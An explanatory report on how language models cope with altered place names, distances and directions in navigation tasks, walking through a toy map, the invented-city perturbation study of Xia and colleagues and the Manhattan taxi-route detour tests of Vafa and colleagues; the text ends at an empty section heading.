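# How Language Models Handle Altered Place Names, Distances and Directions in Navigation Tasks

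## How the tests work and what a good answer looks like

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. That training lets it answer questions, including navigation questions such as which road to take, how far away a place is, and what to do when a road closes. In a navigation test, researchers ask a model such questions and check its answers against a map. In a perturbation test, they also make a controlled change to the input, such as a new street name, a longer road or a left turn in place of a right, and compare the model's answers before and after.

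The comparison is useful because a model can reach a correct answer in several ways. It may have worked out the route from the map, memorised it from its training text, or guessed in a town where most guesses work. When the map changes, a worked-out answer changes with it, unlike a memorised one.

### A toy map

Researchers usually represent a map as a graph, in which places are nodes and the roads between them are edges, each with a direction and a length. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the streets of Manhattan this way for an experiment with taxi routes. The example here needs only five places, and every road runs both ways.

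- School to Market: 3 km, heading east
- Market to Harbour: 2 km, heading north
- Market to Station: 1 km, heading south
- School to Mill: 2 km, heading north
- Mill to Harbour: 4 km, heading east (the straight line is 3 km, but the road bends around a hill)

What is the shortest way by road from the School to the Harbour? The route through the Market is 3 + 2 = 5 km, and the route through the Mill is 2 + 4 = 6 km. So the correct answer is to go east to the Market, then north to the Harbour.

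If we rename the Market "Velm" wherever it appears, the roads stay the same, so the route is still east to Velm, then north, 5 km.

The next test restores the old name and changes a distance, lengthening the road from the School to the Market from 3 km to 5 km. The route through the Market is now 7 km and the route through the Mill is still 6 km, so the correct answer becomes north to the Mill, then east to the Harbour.

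The final test keeps the original map but changes a direction in the instructions. A friend tells a traveller at the School to go east to the Market and then south to the Harbour, but the Harbour is north of the Market, and the road south ends at the Station. A traveller with the map can spot the conflict before setting out, point it out and go north from the Market instead, for 5 km in all. A traveller without a map discovers the mistake at the Station, turns round and arrives after 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7 km. Both have done well, unlike a traveller who stops at the Station and says it is the Harbour.

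### Three kinds of change

Renaming the Market is a meaning-preserving change because the correct answer stays the same, apart from the new name. Lengthening the road changes the correct answer, so it is a meaning-changing change. The friend's directions are an erroneous input because they contradict the environment, and a good system should notice the error or recover from it.

The same kind of edit can fall under any of these headings, depending on the rest of the map and on the question. Adding half a kilometre to the road between the School and the Market changes the shortest distance but not the best route, which changes only if that road grows beyond 4 km. Swapping north and south throughout the map creates no contradiction. It mirrors the town, and the right answer is east, then south. If the Market is renamed only in the first line of the list, a literal reader finds six places and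 can get from the School to the Harbour only by passing the Mill.

Test designers therefore need a rule for deciding which edits should change the answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models react to small changes in wording, counts a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a method called CheckList for testing language software, drew the same distinction earlier. It has "invariance" tests, where the answer should stay the same, and "directional expectation" tests, where it should change in a known way. One of its invariance tests swaps place names in a sentence and checks that the software's judgement of the sentence's sentiment stays the same.

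Erroneous input needs a separate test. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions for a simulated household agent so that they name a room that does not contain the object it must find. The agent should go to the room, search it and then report that the object is not there. It loses marks if it reports this without searching, because otherwise it could get every false instruction right by calling all instructions false.

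This makes the term "robust" ambiguous. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) defines robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays "stable or correct" when its input changes, but a stable answer can be wrong. A model that always says "east, then north" is completely stable. It passes the renaming test but fails the distance test because its answer never changes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural networks fail both by reacting to irrelevant changes and by ignoring relevant ones.

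Tests outside navigation have found the same two faults in language models. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 (the August 2025 version, with minimal reasoning) and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Among word-level changes such as typos and altered spacing, the most damaging one lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 9.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) examined the opposite fault by giving GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash programming puzzles in which a pivotal word had been flipped, such as "max" to "min". Only 54% of the resulting programs counted as having adapted to the change, and even that figure is generous because it includes any program that failed the original puzzle's tests, even if the program was simply broken.

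Ismailov and Asanova also found that, as they deleted more and more of a puzzle's text, the same models kept passing about 85% of the time as long as the function kept its descriptive name. When they replaced the name with a neutral word, the median fell to 65%. A familiar name can bring back a stored answer, which is a good reason to rename places in a map test, even though renaming them should make no difference.

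### Where the map is

In some tests the map is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model was trained on many routes or descriptions but never on the map itself. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained models on local descriptions of an invented town on a 100 × 100 grid, then asked for routes between places that the descriptions had not paired. Researchers can't rename a street in such a learned map by editing a line of text, so they usually interfere with the journey instead. A detour test forces the model off its chosen route and checks whether it still reaches the destination by legal moves.

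In other tests the prompt contains the map, as it would with the toy map. The researcher controls every line, so they can change one number at a time and compute the new correct answer exactly. Real place names complicate this because the model also has general knowledge about them. If a prompt describes a country in which Lyon is north of Paris and asks about that country, a model that answers from the real geography of France gets it wrong. Some tests supply no map, so the model has to answer from general knowledge alone.

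In vision-and-language navigation, the agent has no map and must check its instructions against its surroundings. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as following free-form instructions through a place the agent has never seen. Because the agent sees only what is in front of it, it cannot check a wrong word in the instructions beforehand. It has to walk, look and compare, so recovery matters more than in the other settings.

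A score means little without knowing which of these settings produced it. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018), a working group of Anderson, Chang and colleagues asked navigation researchers to report exactly how much of the test environment an agent had seen in advance.

### Landmark, route and survey knowledge

Most writers still describe what people know about a town using a scheme from the psychologists Siegel and White (1975). Landmark knowledge is recognising places, such as the Harbour. Route knowledge is a sequence of actions, such as "at the School go east, at the Market go north". Survey knowledge is map-like and covers the whole layout, including distances and directions. Siegel and White thought that people acquire these in stages, but evidence that Newman (2007) cites suggests that they develop together. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026), a benchmark of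 geographic questions for language models, sorts its tasks by the same scheme.

Route knowledge fails when the route is blocked. Suppose the road from the Market to the Harbour closes while the traveller is at the Market. The memorised sequence has no next step, but someone who knows the layout can go back to the School and round by the Mill, 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 km. A shortcut straight across the fields from the School to the Harbour requires more, because none of the five roads runs that way. The traveller must combine 3 km east with 2 km north to get a line of about 3.6 km, heading roughly north-east. Truong and colleagues, like most writers, therefore credit both detours and shortcuts to survey knowledge.

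Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, argue that finding a detour takes only a graph, or knowledge of which places connect, and that rough local distances and angles are enough to pick a short one. They argue that only accurate shortcuts need a full survey map. They let 32 people explore a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes and then sent them to objects in it, with barriers across some of the paths. People reached the target on about 60% of the blocked trials, and 90% of those successful detours followed a path they had never walked before. In an earlier study with the same maze, which asked for straight-line shortcuts, half of the participants did little better than chance. Passing a detour test therefore shows that a model has something like a graph of the town, but not that it could point at the Harbour from the School.

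### Keeping score

The success rate is the share of attempts that end at the goal, but how close the agent must get varies. Wang and colleagues give 3 metres as the usual threshold in vision-and-language navigation. Anderson and colleagues recommended twice the width of the agent's body, or 0.4 metres for a typical simulated robot. They also insisted that the agent signal that it has finished, so that it gets no credit for passing the goal without recognizing it.

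Distance from the goal shows how bad a failure was. Anderson and colleagues wanted researchers to measure it along the shortest available path, since an agent can be a metre from its target with a wall in between. At the Mill, a traveller is 3 km from the Harbour in a straight line but 4 km by road. Eight years later, Wang and colleagues still define the field's standard "navigation error" as the straight-line distance. Another measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), multiplies each success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. The traveller who went to the Station by mistake and came back scores 5/7, or about 0.71.

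The legal-move rate is the share of moves that follow a road that exists, and it is the easiest of these numbers to misread. The toy map has five places and four compass directions, which makes 20 possible moves. Ten of them are legal, so random guessing would score 50%. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random without knowing the position still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A perfect record over every possible sequence of moves would prove that a model had recovered the rules, but a nearly perfect record proves much less.

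Vafa and colleagues test whether the model has a coherent internal map. With such a map, the model treats a place as the same place, with the same roads leading out, whichever route leads there. For example, the Harbour should have one road going south and one going west, whether the route comes through the Market or past the Mill.

### Probes

Researchers can also look inside the network with a probe, a small model trained to read a fact, such as current position, from the network's internal activity. For the toy map, they would run the network along thousands of routes, record its activity and true location at each step, train the probe on some of these records and test it on the rest. High accuracy suggests that the network encodes its position, but the probe may have learned the task by itself, a problem Belinkov (2021) discusses at length in *Probing Classifiers*. To check for this,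 Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real probe. If a probe scores 95% on true positions and 90% on random labels, its high accuracy is very little evidence that the network encodes position. Even if the network does encode its position, it may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers alter the stored position and see whether the next move changes to match, as Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) did in *World Modeling in Transformers* with a model trained on Manhattan routes. Probes have found weaker signals in general-purpose models. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), which covers models including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes accounted for at most about 40% of the variation in the spatial quantities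 they were reading, and the features involved in one kind of spatial task overlapped little with those involved in another.

### Models without a routing engine

These tests measure what a model can do without tools. A deployed assistant can often call a routing engine, the software behind map apps, which computes shortest routes exactly. Truong and colleagues left such tools out because they would hide gaps in what the model itself knows, and because some uses have to work offline, quickly or in private. A routing engine would easily account for the longer road to the Market, but if the assistant confused the Station with the Harbour, the engine would return a route to the wrong place.

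## Changing one step of a route: road names, distances and directions compared

Sirui Xia and colleagues, from Fudan University and the technology company ByteDance, compared three kinds of error in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*. Once their model had learned its invented city, they took routes it had got right, changed the road, the distance or the heading in one step, and let the model continue from there. The paper first appeared in May 2025, and the final version came out in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The main results of this test are the same in both versions, but the explanation differs.

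### The invented city

The city is a square, 100 km on each side. About 200 straight roads, each with its own name, cross it from west to east and from south to north, 1 km apart. Xia and colleagues scattered 1,024 places over the city and gave them arbitrary labels, such as "p114", that are unrelated to their locations. They also gave the roads random travel speeds, between 0.8 and 1.2 on an arbitrary scale. The "shortest" route is therefore the quickest one, and the quickest routes are concentrated on the fast roads.

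The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, released in 2024, which has half a billion parameters and is very small by current standards. The first stage of training used statements about pairs of places, for example that one place is 2.5 km from another at a bearing of 135 degrees. The 1,024 places form 1,047,552 pairs, counting each direction separately, and the training text covered 80% of them. The second stage used routes, such as "go north on this road for 2 km, then east on that road for 10 km". The average route was 67 km long and used 5.2 roads. The text in both stages contained no coordinates.

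### How well the model knew the city

After the first stage, the model's answers about pairs absent from its training text were off by an average of 0.11% for distance and 0.79% for bearing. When the training text covered 40% of the pairs, the errors were still only 2.63% and 5.36%.

Xia and colleagues tested the model on routes between 200 places. Its training text included routes connecting these places to the other 824, but none between any two of the 200. The model gave exactly the quickest route in 83.63% of cases, and its routes ended an average of 0.48 km from the destination.

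A harder version left the 200 places out of the route training. The model then never gave the exact route, but its routes ended 10.20 km from the destination on average, compared with 49.81 km for a model that had skipped the first stage. The layout learned from distances and bearings therefore helped the model plan routes.

Even the model that missed by 50 km chose a legal road at 87.97% of its steps, partly because of how answers are scored. The scoring program works out the starting point from the crossing of the first two roads in the answer, so those two steps are almost automatically legal, even in the wrong part of the city.

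When the main model made a mistake on its own, it usually got the distance wrong. Of 39,800 test routes, 5,656 went wrong partway. The cause was a wrong distance in 4,725 of them, a wrong heading in 894 and a wrong road name in only 37.

### Altering one step

For the perturbation test, the researchers took 10,000 routes that the model had planned correctly. In each one they found the step on the fastest road, which they call the critical step, and changed one thing about it:

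- **Road:** they replaced the road with a different one, and adjusted the heading to suit it.
- **Distance:** they replaced the distance with a random one, no longer than the distance left to the destination.
- **Heading:** they reversed it, so that east became west.

The model then had to continue from the altered step. Suppose the correct route is north on Road A for 5 km, east on Road B for 10 km, then north on Road C to the destination. The researchers change the middle step to "west on Road B for 10 km". This edit changes the meaning of the route because the traveller is now 20 km west of Road C, so "north on Road C" is no longer possible. A model that tracks the traveller's position would go back east along Road B or find another way round.

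The road changes are harder to classify. Only two roads meet at any crossing in a grid, so at the crossing of Roads A and B, the only legal alternative to Road B is to stay on Road A. An instruction to take any other road from there would be an error that leaves the final position unclear. Xia and colleagues do not say how they chose the replacement road. If some of the replacements were impossible, the model's low score after road changes is partly due to flawed test inputs.

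### The worst error depends on the measure

The researchers took three measurements after each change. First-road accuracy is the share of cases in which the next road the model named was one the traveller could take. Later-step accuracy is the same share for all the following steps. The final miss is the straight-line distance from the end of the route to the destination.

| Change to the critical step | First-road accuracy | Later-step accuracy | Average final miss |
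|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 km |
| Another road | 11.85% | 62.70% | 26.99 km |
| Another distance | 58.79% | 77.71% | 20.24 km |
| Opposite heading | 43.61% | 74.87% | 56.08 km |

Changing a distance did the least harm on every measure. Changing a road did the most harm to the next step. The model then named a usable road only about one time in eight, which is still better than guessing, since only two of the roughly 200 roads pass through any given crossing. Reversing a heading did the most harm to the final position, leaving the model about twice as far from its destination as changing a road did. That is no closer than a random point in the city would be, since two points chosen at random in a 100 km square are about 52 km apart on average.

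The scoring method may explain how a model could so often name an impossible road and still end up closer to its destination. The researchers' program for scoring ordinary routes keeps moving the traveller after an illegal step, by the stated distance in the stated direction. If they scored the altered routes the same way, a model could lose marks for a wrong street name but still finish fairly near the goal, provided its heading and distance were sensible. A real driver could not follow such a route because the road would not be there.

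The 2026 version of the paper explains the first-road scores by where the traveller ends up. After a changed distance or a reversed heading, the traveller is still on the original fast road, which appears in many training routes. After a changed road, the traveller is often on a slower road that appears less in the training data. The 2025 version instead described reversed headings as the change that put the model on slower roads. The later explanation fits the geometry better, because reversing direction keeps the traveller on the same road.

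But the first-road ranking changed under a different training method. Xia and colleagues also trained a version on questions and answers, where the model learns only from the answers. This version produced better ordinary routes, with 97.34% exactly right, but much worse next steps after a change. First-road accuracy was 8.14% after a changed road, 14.95% after a changed distance and 6.01% after a reversed heading, so the reversal was now the worst for the next step. The final misses were smaller, at 12.42, 9.46 and 40.89 km respectively. In both versions, a reversed heading led to by far the largest final miss.

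### The errors are not the same size

Part of that margin comes from the test itself, because the changes move the traveller by different amounts. Take the 10 km leg east on Road B again, and compare where the traveller should be at the end of it with where each change puts them:

- If the distance becomes 6 km, the traveller is 4 km short of the right place.
- If the traveller stays on Road A and goes north for 10 km, the gap is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 km.
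- If the heading becomes west, the traveller is 10 km west of the crossing and should be 10 km east of it, so the gap is 20 km.

Reversing the direction of a leg always moves its endpoint by twice the leg's length. Changing the distance can move the endpoint that far, but only if the new leg is much longer than the old one.

If the model ignores the change and carries on with its original headings and distances, it will miss the destination by exactly the size of the gap. Reversing a leg creates a gap of twice the leg's length. The average miss after a reversal was 56 km, which is what we would expect from a model that never corrected itself if the altered legs averaged 28 km. The average leg in the training routes was only about 13 km, but the legs on the fastest roads were probably longer. The researchers do not report the length of the altered legs, so we can't tell how much of the 56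 km the model failed to correct and how much it added by getting lost.

A fairer comparison would divide the final miss by the initial gap, so that 0 means full recovery and 1 means the traveller finished as far off course as the change had put them. Reversing a 10 km leg puts the traveller 20 km off course, so a final miss of 10 km would score 0.5. A 4 km error in distance that led to a final miss of 4 km would score 1, because the model would have made up none of the gap, even though the miss is smaller in kilometres.

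Reversing a direction can also take the traveller off the map. For example, a traveller 6 km from the western edge of the city would leave the map by going west for 10 km. Xia and colleagues do not explain how they handled such cases. In their detour test on a model of Manhattan, Beckmann and colleagues avoid the problem by forcing only legal moves from which the goal is still within reach.

The table therefore can't show whether the model understands headings less well than distances. The large miss after a reversal still matters, because a real traveller who goes the wrong way for 10 km is also 20 km from where they should be.

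### Recovery is better at familiar crossings

The quickest routes in this city, which were used for training, turn far more often at some crossings than at others. The busiest crossings, mostly where a fast road meets an ordinary one, had more than 60,000 turns each in the training routes, while others had hardly any. Xia and colleagues used these counts to test whether recovery depends on familiarity with the crossings. They included only cases in which both crossings, the one where the traveller left the route and the one where the traveller arrived, had more than a minimum number of turns. The analysis covered 8,464 cases, and they raised the minimum in steps from 1,000 to 60,000.

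The model recovered better when the crossings were more familiar, choosing more legal roads and ending closer to the destination. At unfamiliar crossings, it was more likely to stop partway through its directions.

Every crossing away from the edge of the grid has two roads and four ways out, so someone with a complete map would find them all about equally easy. The model's uneven performance suggests that it had learned some parts of the road network well and others poorly. The researchers conclude that its knowledge is probably fragmented and local.

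This is unsurprising, because the training routes were all quickest routes and none showed a traveller getting back on course after a wrong turn. For a busy crossing, the training data included thousands of routes that continued from there, and one of them might also suit a lost traveller. The model had very few such examples for a quiet crossing on a slow road.

A smaller experiment supports the idea that training routes matter. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on 4 × 4 grids whose places had new names each time. One version learned from random walks, which wander and double back. Another learned to give the shortest path after reading a walk that visited every place once. The shortest-path model made no errors on the task it was trained for, but scored only 3.6% on straight paths across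 a 5 × 5 grid. The random-walk model predicted valid next steps on a 5 × 5 grid with 98.3% accuracy.

The two models also differed internally. Baumgartner and colleagues erased the network's internal record of earlier direction words, such as "north", at different depths of its 12 layers. The random-walk model still completed loops correctly when they erased the record from the eighth layer on, which suggests that it had already turned the directions into a position. The shortest-path model relied on the direction words throughout. Further training on random walks made it more flexible, but it still relied on them.

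The experiment shows that near-perfect shortest paths can come from a method that fails when the task changes slightly. It does not show that wandering routes would have fixed the model of the 100 km city, because these grids were in the prompt and had only 16 places.

The turning-point analysis does not account for how far each change moved the traveller. Familiar crossings are on fast roads, but they may also be closer together or nearer the middle of the city, so changes involving them may have moved the traveller a shorter distance. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar crossings where the changes moved the traveller equally far would show whether distance explains the result.

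### Is an error of 3 km good enough?

Xia and colleagues also trained a probe to read the traveller's coordinates at the end of each step of unaltered routes. The probe had an R² of 0.99 for both coordinates, meaning that its predictions accounted for 99% of the variation in the true values. Its estimates were on average 3.01 km from the true position.

An error of 3 km is large in a city with a road every kilometre, but R² still looks high because the city is much larger than the error. If positions are spread evenly over 100 km, their variance is 100²/12, or about 833 km². An R² of 0.99 leaves 1% of that unexplained, or 8.3 km², which gives a typical error of √8.3, or 2.9 km, in each direction. The researchers report similar errors of about 2.6 km in each direction.

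To tell one road from the next, the probe's error has to be less than half a kilometre. A typical error of 0.5 km would require an R² of about 0.9997. With a typical error of 2.6 km, the probe would place the traveller in the right area, but on the right north–south road only about 15% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve.

On ordinary routes, 96.07% of the model's steps followed a legal road, even though only two roads meet at each crossing. It could hardly have managed this with a position estimate no more accurate than the probe's. The network may hold a more exact position than the probe can read, in which case some of the 3 km is the probe's own error. Or the model may not choose roads by position, and may have only route knowledge, such as which road comes up after a certain distance on another. The collapse in first-road accuracy after a changed road fits the second explanation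 better, although a position signal that is precise on familiar routes and imprecise elsewhere would produce the same result.

The error also depends on the type of probe. The 3.01 km figure comes from a small neural network with two hidden layers. When the researchers used a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, the average error rose to 18.68 km and R² fell to about 0.68. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a large gap like this as a sign that the model stores the information in a non-linear form. But a more powerful probe can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activity.

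In a grid city, that work is quite simple. After "north on Road A for 5 km, then east on Road B for 10 km", the traveller is as far north as Road B and 10 km east of Road A. The probe could calculate this position from the two road locations and one distance, even if the network had never combined them. The same probe had an average error of 30.39 km on the original model, before it had learned the city. The trained network must therefore supply something useful, but that could be the location of each road rather than the traveller's position.

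*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares a probe's score with a floor, the score that simple features of the text would achieve alone. For places in New York the floor was high, probably because many of the names include a borough. In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), a probe recovered about half of the variation in the latitude and longitude of real places from simple word vectors, which reflect only which words tend to occur together. The invented city's labels are arbitrary, so its place names don't give such clues. Comparing the probe's score with a floor based on the last two roads and the last distance would show how much the network adds to what is already in the text.

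Xia and colleagues point out that a model can give the right distances without a neat internal layout of the places. The question-and-answer version of the model was even better at distances between places, with an average error of 0.003%, but the probe missed the places' locations by 23.10 km on average, compared with 1.18 km for the main version after the same stage.

The researchers did not probe the model on the altered routes, where the results would be most useful. After a reversed step, a probe might decode the traveller's position as where the reversed step leads, which would mean the model had represented the change but could not plan a way back. If the probe instead decoded the position where the original route would have led, the model had not represented the change at all. Both failures would look the same in the table, but they would call for different remedies.

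### One small model in a grid city

The perturbation results in the table come from a single model with half a billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models of late 2026. Xia and colleagues also tried larger versions of Qwen2.5, with up to 7 billion parameters. These were slightly better at ordinary routes, with the largest getting 91.6% exactly right compared with 89.0% for the smallest in the same comparison, but they were no better at recovering from a change. The researchers used the same training settings for every size, which may have held the larger models back. With those settings, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B got no routes exactly right, so the method does not work equally well for every model.

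The city is also unusually regular. Real streets bend, end and change names, and a reversed heading may be impossible on a one-way street. When the researchers trained the model on 1,000 real places, it still learned distances and bearings, with average errors of 0.30% and 0.53%, but they did not test routes between those places.

Finally, the researchers changed the model's own partial route, not a request from a user. The training had damaged the model's general language ability, so it could not say that something looked wrong. A chatbot that receives bad directions in a prompt can question them, though it may not. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), 42 model versions reached the target on two small maps in 78.84% of attempts with helpful directions and 3.77% with misleading ones.

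## Forced detours in a model trained on Manhattan taxi routes

Xia and colleagues used an invented city with a regular grid, and each altered route contained one bad step. Vafa and colleagues had already run a harsher test in 2024 on the real streets of Manhattan. They trained models on millions of routes, repeatedly forced them off course, and drew the street map that the models' answers implied. They concluded that a model can give almost perfect directions around a city without having a coherent map of it. Several later teams have reused their data and tests, some to build on that conclusion and others to dispute it.

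### From taxi rides to training text

The study starts from public records of New York taxi rides between January and March 2014, with the coordinates of each pickup and drop-off. Vafa and colleagues matched these points to a map graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Every street has one of eight compass directions, and no intersection has two exits in the same direction. A typical intersection has two exits.

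The records do not show which way the taxis went, so the researchers generated the routes themselves, in three ways:

- Shortest paths: the shortest route between the two ends of each ride. This gave 2.9 million routes, with an average of about 38 moves.
- Noisy shortest paths: the shortest route after adding a random delay to every street, as traffic would. The researchers drew 50 different sets of delays and got 31 million routes, with an average of about 52 moves.
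- Random walks: a random starting point followed by random legal turns, with the destination wherever the walk happens to stop. These 91 million routes average about 49 moves and owe nothing to the taxi records except the city.

In the training text, each route is a line of codes for the start, the destination, the turns ("N", "NE", "E" and so on) and the end of the trip, with no street names, distances or coordinates. Vafa and colleagues used this text to train models from scratch with the GPT-2 architecture in two sizes, 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They kept whichever size did better on routes held back from training, which was the small one for shortest paths and the large one for the other two sets. The models were not trained on any English text, so they have no general knowledge of New York.

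By the usual standards, all three models learned the city well. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were legal and reached the destination, even though the start and destination had never appeared together in training. Of the shortest-path model's routes, 97% were the true shortest path. Each model's top choice for a single move was legal almost 100% of the time. A probe could also identify the current intersection from the network's activity, with 91% accuracy for the shortest-path model, 92% for the noisy one and 99% for the random-walk one.

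### When are two positions different?

Vafa and colleagues use automata theory to argue that these checks are too easy. They treat the city as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the legal moves from each state and where each move leads. A taxi's state consists of its current location and its destination. The destination is included because the trip can legally end only there. This gives 4,580 × 4,580, or about 21 million, states, plus one for a finished trip. The route the taxi took to an intersection is not part of the state because it doesn't affect what the taxi can do next.

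According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, two states in an automaton without duplicate states differ if and only if some continuation is legal from one and not from the other. That continuation may be long. For example, a one-way street might run north through five crossings, with no exit until the fifth, where taxis can only turn east. If one taxi is at the second crossing and another is at the third, both can go north twice, but only the first can go north a third time.

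A model that confused these two taxis would still get their next two moves right. Cumulative Connect-4, the disk-dropping game in which random guesses are nearly always legal, is a more extreme case. Suppose two boards are six rows high and empty except for the left-hand column, which holds two disks on the first board and three on the second. The shortest sequence that tells them apart is four more disks in that column, which fit on the first board but not on the second. Only one of the 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 possible four-move sequences reveals the difference. On a taller board, the revealing sequence can be hundreds of moves long. A model can therefore get nearly every single move right without tracking the position, because the few moves it gets wrong may be exactly the ones that separate one state from another.

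### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations, using two measures. Both need a definition of what a model "allows", because a language model gives every possible move at least a tiny probability. They count a move as allowed if its probability is above 1%.

Compression means recognising the same place after different routes. On the toy map from the start of the report, one taxi goes from the School to the Harbour through the Market (east, north), and another goes past the Mill (north, east). Both are heading for the Station, so both can continue "south, south, end". Suppose the model allows this after the first route, but after the second gives the last move south a probability of only 0.4%. This is a compression error, because the model treats the Market as having a road to the Station after one route but not after the other.

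To measure compression in Manhattan, the researchers pick a random state and two routes of equal length to it. They have the model generate 30 complete continuations after one route, then check that it also allows every move in them after the other route. A single failure gives the pair a score of 0.

Distinction is about telling different places apart. In the example of the one-way street, a model makes a distinction error if it allows "north, north, north" for both taxis, or for neither. The researchers score this in two ways:

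- Recall is the share of truly separating continuations that the model allows after the correct route only.
- Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that really do separate the two states.

If the model allowed both "north, north, north" and "east" for the first taxi only, its recall would be 1 but its precision would be 1/2, because neither taxi can go east yet.

| Training routes | Legal next move | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
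|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (untrained model) | 3% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The legal-move test doesn't separate the three trained models, but the new measures clearly do. The random-walk model almost always distinguishes two different states, though half the time it treats two routes to the same state differently. The other two models do badly on all the new measures.

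### How harsh are these scores?

The distinction scores are probably unfair to the models trained on shortest paths. Suppose two taxis are at the same intersection, one bound for Harlem and the other for Wall Street. A model trained only on efficient routes will send one north and the other south, and may give each taxi's opposite move a probability below 1%. Both moves are legal for both taxis, so the measure counts this as a mistake, although it may only reflect a sensible preference for efficient routes. Compression does not have this problem, because both routes in a pair share a destination as well as a location. But its test routes are random walks, which resemble the random-walk model's training data and differ greatly from the data used to train the other two models.

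Compression is also strict because a single failed check fails a whole pair of routes. If the 30 continuations average 40 moves, each pair involves 1,200 checks. A model that passed 99.94% of them, with its failures scattered at random, would still fail about half of the pairs and score about 0.50. When the researchers looked only one move ahead, the random-walk model's compression was 100%.

A model can pass the test, though. Vafa and colleagues also applied it to two existing models of the board game Othello. The one trained on artificial games scored 0.98 for compression, and the one trained on real championship games scored 0.00.

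The 1% threshold also matters a good deal. In a smaller run with several thresholds, the random-walk model's compression was 0.16 with a threshold of 10%, 0.46 with 1% and 0.79 with 0.01%. At 0.01%, its distinction scores were still 1.00 and 0.97, close to a perfect map. At one in a million, compression reached 0.99 but distinction recall fell to 0.11, because the model now allowed almost anything. Vafa and colleagues say that every model is incoherent at every threshold. That is clearly true of the shortest-path model, whose distinction scores never rose above 0.38, but how incoherent the random-walk model looks depends on the threshold.

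The researchers also gave general chatbots a version of the test based on a puzzle about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression. The largest version of Qwen 1.5 had the best compression score, 0.53. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the seating puzzle doesn't involve streets, so these results are weak evidence about how a current chatbot handles a map.

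### What the detours did

The detour test avoids most of these arguments about thresholds because the model only has to reach its destination. The model receives a new start and destination and gives directions one move at a time. At each move, the researchers have a fixed chance of overruling it. They substitute a randomly chosen legal move in a random detour, and the legal move the model ranked lowest in an adversarial one. They always leave a legal way to reach the destination within 100 moves, so a perfect map would score 1.00 throughout.

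A detour of this kind changes the meaning of the input, because the correct directions from the new position are different. It is not an error, because every forced move follows a real street and appears in the model's input.

| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
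| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The percentages are the probability of a detour at each move, and the scores are the share of trips that stayed legal and reached the destination. Standard errors of up to 0.05 suggest about 100 trips per score, so small differences between scores mean little. The noisy model's better result with adversarial detours at 1% is probably due to chance.

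When each move had a 1% chance of a forced detour, the model's score fell from 0.99 to 0.69, about what it would be if a single detour always ruined the trip. On a trip of 38 moves, the chance of meeting no detour is 0.99³⁸, or about 68%. If the model completed 99% of those trips and none of the others, it would score 0.68, and the actual scores were 0.69 and 0.66. The same pattern holds for the noisy model. Its routes are longer, at about 52 moves, so only 59% of its trips would avoid a detour. The same calculation predicts a score of 0.57, and the actual scores average 0.58.

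This also explains why the type of detour made so little difference to the models. If any departure from the planned route causes a model to fail, it hardly matters whether the detour was random or was the turn the model rated least likely.

The random-walk model, by contrast, completed every test trip when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a detour, or about five detours in a typical trip. It still completed 97% of trips when random moves replaced half of its own. Its completion rate fell sharply only when three quarters of its moves were replaced, to 74% with random moves and 51% with the moves it ranked lowest.

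### Why did random walks work better?

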